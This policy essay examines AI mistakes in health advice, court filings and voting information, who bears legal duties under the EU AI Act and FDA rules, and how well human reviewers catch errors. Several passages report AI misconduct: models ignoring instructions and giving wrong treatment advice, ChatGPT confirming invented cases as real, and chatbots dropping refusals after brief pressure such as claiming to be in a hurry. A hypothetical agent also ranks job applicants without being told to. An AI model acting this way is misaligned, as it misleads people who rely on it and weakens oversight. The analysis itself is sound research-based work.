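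Some of these violations were the right thing to do. For the overdose, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, the standard antidote. A bystander should do all of this, and a model that obeyed the instructions would not have advised it. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their own examples seem to contradict this. Llama-3 suggested aspirin for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by a bleed.

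The experiment tested only written instructions, so stronger controls, such as a separate filter or the fixed dose limits in UpDoc, might still work. Nobody appears to have repeated it on 2026 models. Newer models follow complicated instructions better, so the rates may well be lower now. But Healey and colleagues' insulin tests show that current models readily advise on treatment when nobody has told them not to.

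### A health product for people who were already asking

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, citing existing demand. The product was a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and opened it first to a small group from a waiting list. The company said more than 260 physicians had helped shape it by giving feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times.

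Companies have good reasons to build AI health products. People were already asking general-purpose tools about their health, refusing to answer would send many of them to a worse source, and a company that expects health questions can train and test its models for them. But a product with a medical name and access to someone's blood tests can lower the error rate and still do more harm if people trust it with more serious decisions.

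Among people with access to the separate health space, more than 70% of health conversations still took place outside it, even though ChatGPT suggested moving there when one began elsewhere. When OpenAI opened the product to US adults in July, it let ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. This was more convenient and matched where people were already discussing their health, but it also removed the clearest boundary between health advice and everything else.

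Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judged urgency. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, although the patient needed to go to hospital at once.

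That rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested. The first two were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The product underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a further test with a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such mistake in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the rate was 17%.

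The study also found that a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which do nothing to reduce the danger, the banner never appeared.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test made the model choose one of four letters and banned clarifying questions, whereas real users get a written answer and can reply. This is a fair criticism of the 52%, although real users may also leave out symptoms that the researchers supplied. OpenAI has since replaced the underlying models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash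 did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Because the two tests used different cases and methods, these results don't show how much the models have improved.

### Invented citations in court

In law, it is unusually easy to trace how the use of a tool led to an error, because courts publish what went wrong. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. A New York lawyer filed a brief citing fake decisions generated by ChatGPT, and later told the judge he had thought it was a kind of search engine. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

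Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it had passed 500 cases, and Charlotin was adding two or three a day. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, often because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

The count is a minimum, because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a court handled without a written decision. We also can't calculate an error rate from it, since nobody knows how many filings involved AI. More cases could mean that more lawyers use chatbots, that more judges check citations, or both.

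Courts have responded with a wide range of penalties:

- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers. She removed three of them from the case and referred them to the state bar.
- In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a claim for about £89 million in England, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that the worst cases could lead to prosecution.
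- In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that relied on two invented decisions, which probably came from AI. An appeal court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer who had drafted it $2,500.

The divorce case is the most worrying because the error took effect. A lawsuit has more checks than almost any other setting, with an opponent who gains by finding mistakes and a judge who can look up every citation. An invented case is also easy to disprove once someone looks. Legal advice that a chatbot gives a tenant at home has none of these checks, and no database tracks tenants who moved out because a chatbot invented a law.

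### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Like the tenant, voters usually check a chatbot's answer alone or not at all. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded, commissioned the test. Researchers took questions from Google's most common search suggestions and put them to the tools for 63 close races.

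In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to these questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The tools also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

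The harm a wrong answer does depends on local rules. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones. Michigan also lets people register in person up to election day, so a voter who missed the real deadline could still register and vote. In a state without that option, the same mistake would keep the person from voting.

McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran a smaller test, in which its reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots for help choosing candidates. All five refused at first. After only two or three prompts, which often included telling the chatbot that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter.

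Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports the companies' replies. OpenAI said NPR's test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit did part of its research through the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared responses from that interface with those on Claude's website and found them similar. Anthropic also said Claude's lists followed the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that it had recently updated the model's instructions. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, Meta pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, didn't reply.

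OpenAI's objection is about the lists of candidates, so it doesn't explain the wrong deadlines. Anthropic's objection directly addresses the error rate, but the nonprofit's comparison makes it less convincing.

Schaul and Duncan, reporters at the *Washington Post*, asked six chatbots to make voter guides for an address in every US county. In 48% of more than 3,000 guides, the chatbot didn't name the congressional district. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time, or in about 11% of all guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, mainly because they usually named no district, which is a crude version of the reject option.

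Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to websites largely written by AI. ChatGPT placed a Georgia county in the wrong district because it relied on one such site, whose owner was surprised that anyone cited it. If several chatbots draw on the same inaccurate page, a voter who checks one against another may get the same wrong answer twice.

Providers responded quickly once reporters showed them the problem. Amazon paused voter guides in Alexa, its voice assistant, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled such requests. Late in the campaign, on 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included information from Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with election officials. The *Post* still concluded that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors. Neither test followed real voters, so nobody knows how many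 acted on a wrong answer.

### What people gain

The same uses also help people, sometimes a great deal. The New Republic repeats the account of a man in Baltimore who once spent about 20 hours researching a ballot and needed one hour with Claude's summaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidate was closest to his views. Few people would otherwise watch the whole forum. A voter who reads a summary with a mistake may still be better informed than one who guesses based on a name or a party.

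In health, people gain the most from general-purpose tools where no professional is available. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and that people in underserved rural areas of the US send nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week. These figures show that people want help when and where it is scarce, but they don't measure the quality of the help.

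The evidence on the quality of the answers is better. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these replies with those of several models. They rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above the physicians' answers, and found that it missed warning signs and failed to ask for important context less often. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a comparison of written replies doesn't capture the advantages of a doctor who can examine the patient. Even so, most people who ask a chatbot at night would not otherwise get an unhurried written answer from a doctor.

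OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the share before or after. A fall from 10% to 2.9% would leave far more flagged responses than a fall from 0.1% to 0.029%, and OpenAI reports billions of health messages each week.

People can also make poor decisions with a model that gives good answers. In a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in only about a third, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models were from 2024, and newer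 ones are better at asking for missing facts, which may have closed part of the gap.

Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose a diabetic child shows signs of ketoacidosis at night, and a chatbot wrongly advises seeing a doctor within two days. If the parent would have waited for an appointment a week later, the advice gets the child seen several days sooner, though perhaps still too late to save the child. If the parent would have driven straight to hospital, it delays treatment that the child may need within hours. The provider's logs contain the same conversation in both cases, with no record of what the parent would otherwise have done.

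## Who is responsible for a high-stakes use the maker did not plan?

In both the EU and the US, a maker's legal duties depend mainly on the use it intends for its product. In the US, for example, a fridge magnet becomes a medical device if the maker sells it to relieve arthritis.

Basing a maker's duties on the use it describes works well for ordinary products. Regulators have to decide which duties apply before a product goes on sale, when nobody has used it yet, and a maker can work out its duties from its own plans. The rule also spares a kitchen knife maker from meeting the standards for scalpels just because somebody might use its knives for surgery. Its weakness is that makers write the descriptions themselves.

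Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider's materials are the evidence of that purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, what happens after the sale doesn't change whether the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, and a tool intended to influence voters is high-risk even if it fails to do so.

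Article 3(13) of the Act separately defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that a provider could reasonably expect. Misuse here doesn't have to be deliberate abuse. It can include a parent asking a homework chatbot about insulin, even if the parent only wants a correct answer.

Only the intended purpose determines the risk tier. The provider of a high-risk system must also assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. The maker of a CV-ranking tool therefore has to consider that a manager might use it to choose whom to dismiss. The maker of a writing assistant outside the high-risk tier has no such duty, even if the maker can easily foresee that recruiters will use it to rank CVs.

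### When a general-purpose tool counts as intended for hiring

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, published in May 2026, would close part of this gap. It applies when a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable" across many contexts and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission would then treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The system would count as high-risk from the start, and its maker would have the provider's duties.

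A disclaimer alone doesn't prevent this. If the terms of service rule out recruitment but the company's website shows a manager shortlisting applicants, the website can outweigh the terms. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), concludes that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes. It adds that many providers explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions when they market such tools.

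AI companies' current usage policies might not count as excluding high-risk uses. Anthropic lets customers rank job candidates with Claude if a qualified person reviews the result. But under the European Commission's draft, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier just by requiring human review. Anthropic's condition could even be evidence that the company expects customers to rank candidates. If regulators apply the draft as written, a chatbot company would have to ban such uses consistently or meet the high-risk duties when they take effect in December 2027.

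The guidelines' clearest example of a sufficient limit concerns elections. Annex III covers AI intended to influence how people vote, such as an app that asks about someone's views and names the closest party. A general-purpose chatbot falls outside this category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly replying that it cannot give voting advice. It also falls outside if it gives only neutral facts, such as where to vote and how to register. Users see this kind of limit in the conversation, whereas few read the terms of service.

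The draft doesn't specify how reliable the refusal must be. In NPR's test before the US midterms, four of the five chatbots abandoned their refusals after a few more prompts. A European regulator could reasonably classify such a chatbot as high-risk or not. The example also doesn't take accuracy into account, so a chatbot that gives a neutral but wrong registration deadline is not high-risk, even though the mistake could keep someone from voting.

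*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the European Partnership for Democracy, welcomes the idea that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool. But it describes the rule as "somewhat buried in the drafting" and asks the Commission to state which safeguards are enough.

Industry groups want the opposite change. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups fear the guidelines will classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. In its response to the consultation, BSA (2026), a software industry association, asked the Commission to provide greater legal certainty and to delete the sentence in paragraph 12 about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses, so that only the intended purpose counts.

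BSA has a point, because the Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, while the draft uses foreseeability as evidence of that purpose. The objection is weaker when a company advertises its chatbot for any task at work, since that includes hiring. Deleting the sentence would also change less than BSA might hope, because the sentence before it already says that a system marketed without consistent limits is intended for high-risk uses.

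### When the customer becomes the provider

If a maker does exclude high-risk uses properly, a customer may ignore the exclusion. Article 25 then moves the provider's duties to the customer. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists three ways for a deployer or another company to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
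- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A customer can do the last of these without changing the software. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) explains that the legal trigger is the change of purpose, not a technical change. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft.

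The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. The July amendments specify that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

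This waiver makes disclaimers valuable to makers. An employer that uses a system to rank job applicants despite the maker's clear ban takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system, including testing and documentation, but has no right to the maker's information on how the model fails. The waiver is fair in one respect, since it spares makers from having to assist customers who break their terms. But it also lets a maker keep quiet about a known fault that it could describe in an email, and the applicants harmed by that fault never agreed to the terms.

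The waiver may not cover everything. Article 25(4) separately requires companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and access the provider needs. Schnurr points out that this paragraph contains no waiver, so it is unclear whether a maker that has banned high-risk uses could still owe the provider some help.

Paragraph 12 also limits the effect of a disclaimer. If the maker clearly bans a use and its marketing is consistent with the ban, a customer who ignores the ban takes on the provider's duties. If the marketing contradicts the ban, the system is high-risk from the start and the maker keeps those duties.

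The digital rights organisation CDT Europe also finds the boundary unclear. Its consultation response, summarised in CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, asked the Commission to specify when deployers that change a system's purpose take on the provider's responsibilities. It also asked for broader high-risk categories in areas such as welfare and migration. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

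### An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 400 applications for 20 jobs and wants AI to help with the shortlist. The table shows who would probably have the provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply, if regulators follow the draft guidelines.

| What the chain does | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| Buys a vendor's ranking tool and uses it as sold | The vendor |
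| Adapts that tool to choose staff for promotion | The chain |
| Ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose maker clearly excludes hiring | The chain |
| Does the same with a chatbot marketed for any task | The maker |
| Gives all staff a chatbot, which some recruiters use to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |
| Gives an AI agent access to its systems, and the agent starts ranking applicants without instructions to do so | Unclear |

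Hiring is one of thousands of uses for a maker's system. The maker can predict that some customers will rank applicants, but it doesn't know which ones, for what jobs or with what checks. Schnurr notes that a maker may be unable to monitor every use when many customers build on its system. The Act also doesn't appear to require customers to tell the maker when they change a system's purpose.

The vendor's position is the clearest. Its software sends a job description and a batch of CVs to the maker's chatbot with carefully written instructions, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The vendor chose the purpose, so it is the provider, even though it didn't train the model and may understand little about how the model works. If the maker replaces the model and the rankings change, the vendor may have to assess the whole system again, unless its original assessment anticipated such a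 change.

The employer has only the lighter duties of a deployer if it uses the vendor's product as sold. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer reconfigures a ranking tool for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds video analysis. These changes are likely to make the retailer a provider. Adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, is harder to classify because either could change who gets an interview without any change to the code.

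Everyday use of a general chatbot is the hardest case to classify. Reformatting CVs can be exempt, but the European Commission's draft treats it as high-risk to produce competence profiles that determine who reaches the shortlist. A recruiter's request for a summary of each CV falls somewhere between the two, especially if the summaries mention weaknesses. An applicant's request that the same chatbot tailor a CV to the job is not high-risk, because the applicant is not selecting candidates.

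A team may start using AI for hiring without any manager deciding to. One recruiter asks for a summary of an application, a colleague asks for a comparison of applicants, and a month later the team is asking for the ten best. Schnurr wants guidance on such gradual changes, but also warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. That would be a heavy burden for a company with two people in HR. But a high threshold would leave applicants unprotected whenever an employer avoids making a formal decision.

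Agents add another difficulty, because Article 25 is written for cases where a person or company changes the purpose. If the chain asks an agent to fill its vacancies as cheaply as possible, the agent may rank the applicants without being told to. It would make sense to hold the chain responsible, since it gave the agent the goal and access to the applications, but the Act doesn't clearly do so.

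### Whether health chatbots are already medical devices

US law also relies on the maker's intention, but the FDA looks for *objective intent*, which it can infer from a company's conduct as well as its claims. If a company says its product is not for medical use but its conduct suggests otherwise, the FDA can doubt the disclaimer.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre, argues on this basis that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device. One medical function can be enough, they write, even if the rest of the product only supports a healthy lifestyle. The FDA can then consider how customers use the product, how it works and how the company distributes it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and Martin and Peile argue that if it doesn't stop them from seeking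 a diagnosis, the lack of a barrier is an intentional part of the design. They conclude that the intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should have to act.

OpenAI's disclaimer of diagnosis and treatment may be sincere. The company says the product supports medical care without replacing it. The uses it promotes, such as understanding test results, preparing for appointments and exploring wellness strategies, are worthwhile even if no one relies on the product for a diagnosis.

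The Petrie-Flom argument is weakest where it infers that a company intends a use from its failure to prevent it. Search engine companies also know that people look up their symptoms, and let them. Martin and Peile partly base their claim about missing safeguards on the product's advertising, which doesn't show what the software does in a conversation. Under an FDA regulation revised in 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for something else doesn't alone show that the company intends that use. This protection doesn't literally cover an unauthorised chatbot for consumers, but it suggests that the FDA would want more evidence than usage figures.

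Martin and Peile note that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to records that users upload, unlike a medical website that shows everyone the same page. A company that asks for someone's blood tests invites questions about what the results mean for that person, and the answer may be close to a diagnosis. This is a better argument than the one about missing barriers, but it applies less well to a general chatbot without access to medical records.

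If the FDA agreed, OpenAI would be selling a device without authorisation. The company would have to seek clearance, change the product or withdraw it, unless the agency chose not to enforce the rules. The FDA's August discussion paper did not settle the question. Now that ChatGPT can use health records in any conversation, regulating only the health function would be harder.

In Europe, paragraph 12 could make a general chatbot high-risk for hiring, but not necessarily for insulin advice. That use would normally be high-risk only through EU medical device law, which has its own test of intended purpose. Article 25 can't pass duties to a parent at home. Because the maker has disclaimed the use and there is no employer or hospital, nobody has high-risk duties for the chatbot's answer.

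### Who should have the duties

In recital 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, EU lawmakers call for "a fair sharing of responsibilities" among the companies involved. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists four kinds of company: those that provide a model, those that train it further, those that build it into products and those that use it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to choose between such parties in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which was to make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it.

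Calabresi's test assigns duties differently for different errors. Suppose 10,000 employers rank applicants with the same chatbot, and it marks down anyone with a career gap. If each employer has to run a €5,000 test to discover this, together they spend €50 million. The maker could run a similar test once and correct the model for everyone. But suppose one hospital gives the model an outdated list of nursing qualifications, so that it rejects good nurses. The maker would probably never find out, while the hospital could notice the mistake in an afternoon.

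Makers can foresee common uses. OpenAI counts health questions in its own logs, so it should expect some about insulin. It can also prevent some of the harm. Healey and colleagues' results suggest that a model that always asked about recent doses and meals might avoid many of the errors. But if makers had the full high-risk duties for every use they can foresee, many would block those uses. Employers would lose little if a chatbot refused to rank applicants, because they could buy a specialised tool, but a parent at night may have no other source of advice, and a refusal could be worse than an imperfect answer.

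Deployers can be given the duties because they know the purpose, the people affected and what happens to the output, and they can stop using the system. This also keeps general tools available for harmless work. But a small employer can't examine a model's training or find rare errors in 400 applications. Some employers would respond by banning chatbots, and the survey by Gillespie and colleagues suggests that many employees would ignore the ban. Consumer use has no deployer to take on the duties.

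The alternative is to base duties on what a model can do, as the Act does for general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now enforces these rules, which require providers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The advantage is that these duties apply before anyone knows how people will use the model, and a disclaimer can't remove them. Regulators can also foresee dangers common to many uses, and the model's provider can reduce them for all its customers at once.

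But capability is a poor guide to ordinary errors. A cheap, weak model may be more likely to give a wrong insulin dose than an advanced one. If the duties on advanced models raised prices or delayed releases, some customers would switch to models that make more mistakes. Rules based on capability therefore suit dangers that grow with a model's abilities, but they can't replace checks on how people use models.

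For hiring, Article 25 sensibly gives most of the duties to the employer or vendor, who chooses the use and can check its effects. The waiver is harder to justify, because a maker can easily share what it knows about its model's failures, even with an unwanted customer. When consumers ask health questions, only the maker can act.

Lawmakers could require makers to test and monitor the most common high-stakes uses among their users. This would be a smaller burden than applying the full high-risk duties to every foreseeable use, and makers couldn't avoid it by rewriting their websites. The duty would have to include finding out what those uses are, because otherwise makers would have a reason not to look.

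## How much protection does human review give?

The EU AI Act, the US rules on clinical decision support and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic all rely on a person to stop a system's costly mistakes. How much protection this gives depends on the share of mistakes the person catches. In the earlier letter example, where each error cost €500, a €3 check paid for itself because the checker caught 80% of errors. A checker who caught only half would prevent an average loss of €2.50 per letter, which is less than the check costs, so the deployer would do better to send the letters unread. The check in this example saves money only if the checker catches more than 60% of errors.

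### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. The physicians shown errors made the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, and all six cases were equally hard, the physicians got about 62% of those three right.

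NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The advice misled physicians despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group and so can't show whether the training helped.

Explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in these answers were GPT-4's own, not planted by the researchers. Radiologists repeated its wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the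 time with the bare answer and 30% of the time with the reasoning. With the list, they repeated a wrong top entry 63% to 80% of the time.

The group that saw the reasoning was also right 12.2 percentage points more often than the group without AI. The other two formats brought gains too small to distinguish from chance. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the groups were not judging the same errors. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The result for the list still raises doubts about the FDA's earlier policy, which expected decision support software to offer several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth option.

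*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the harm.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases where they could see it and 38.8% where they couldn't. Many of the shared mistakes would therefore have happened anyway, and the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. Overall,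 the assistant seemed to help. Doctors could give up to three final diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations where they saw the suggestions and 62.3% where they didn't. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the steepest fall in accuracy, an older one that didn't involve language models. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

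### Reviewers outside medicine

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with the original table on the same screen. Workers corrected 82% of the figures that contained a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell. They corrected only 31% of the figures when seeing the mistake required applying a rule from the instructions.

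If 1% of outputs contain an error and each error costs €500, a €3 check that catches 82% of errors prevents €4.10 of harm on average, while one that catches 31% prevents only €1.55. The same people had both catch rates, on different kinds of error, so a deployer needs to specify the kind of error when giving a reviewer's catch rate. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

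Experts are only moderately good at telling sound AI output from faulty output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score educational videos, then showed them an AI's scores and reasons and warned them to verify these, not copy them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts spotted 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. At the same rates, experts checking 10,000 letters, 1% of which contained errors, would flag 44 faulty letters and 990 correct ones.

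In one experiment from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 359 participants could consult a chatbot on reasoning problems. Those who did followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* adds that a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Beck and colleagues offered money without feedback, which may be why the money had no effect. Employers can rarely give instant feedback, because nobody yet knows which outputs are wrong.

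Discrimination is especially hard to catch, since each decision can look reasonable by itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany AI advice on whom to hire or lend to. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. In its account of the work, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A recruiter who reads every CV after the software has ranked them may therefore do little to correct a biased ranking.

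Some evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, an article on voice tools in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies, but five of them used online workers with no stake in the task. Experts doing tasks like their usual work showed a much weaker effect or none. The mammogram readers are an exception, so familiarity with the work doesn't always prevent automation bias.

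### Which of these rates are comparable

Only Beck and colleagues measured a catch rate directly. Others counted how often people repeated a wrong answer, which gives only an upper limit on the catch rate, because someone who rejects one wrong diagnosis may replace it with another.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Wrong figures that workers corrected | 31% to 82% | 31% to 82% |
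| Spitzer and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists repeated | 25% to 80% | At most 20% to 75% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses that doctors repeated | 56% | At most 44% |
| Shaw and Nave | Wrong answers that people followed | 80% | At most 20% |

The Pakistani trial and the mammogram study measured accuracy, which also depends on how hard the cases were. A low figure from a pathology study must be interpreted even more carefully. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. The paper reports automation bias of about 7%, because the experts changed a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments. Those 560 include all the cases where the AI was right, so the figure can't be compared with the 80% from Shaw and Nave.

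It would be a mistake to put any of these numbers straight into the formula for discharge letters or job applications, but they show that 80% is an optimistic assumption for errors that take judgement to see. A deployer who hasn't measured its own reviewers has no good reason to assume they reach the 60% that the €500 case requires.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to people overlooking signs of error, believing the system knows better than they do, and preferring mental shortcuts. Some of this is deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy just as clearly when it was labelled as coming from a human.

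A reviewer also has less reason to search when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if the reviewer misses it. To minimise the total time, the reviewer should check until undetected errors remain in about 0.85% of drafts, which is 5/(600 − 10). If one draft in ten contains an error, that takes about 12 minutes per draft and catches 92% of the errors. If only one in fifty does, it takes about four minutes and catches 58%.

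In this model, replacing the first system with the second saves time, but the same number of errors gets through. The model also implies that a sensible reviewer catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. In the experiments where the error rate is known, between a fifth and more than half of the AI's answers were wrong, so their results probably overstate how well review would work if only one answer in a hundred were wrong.

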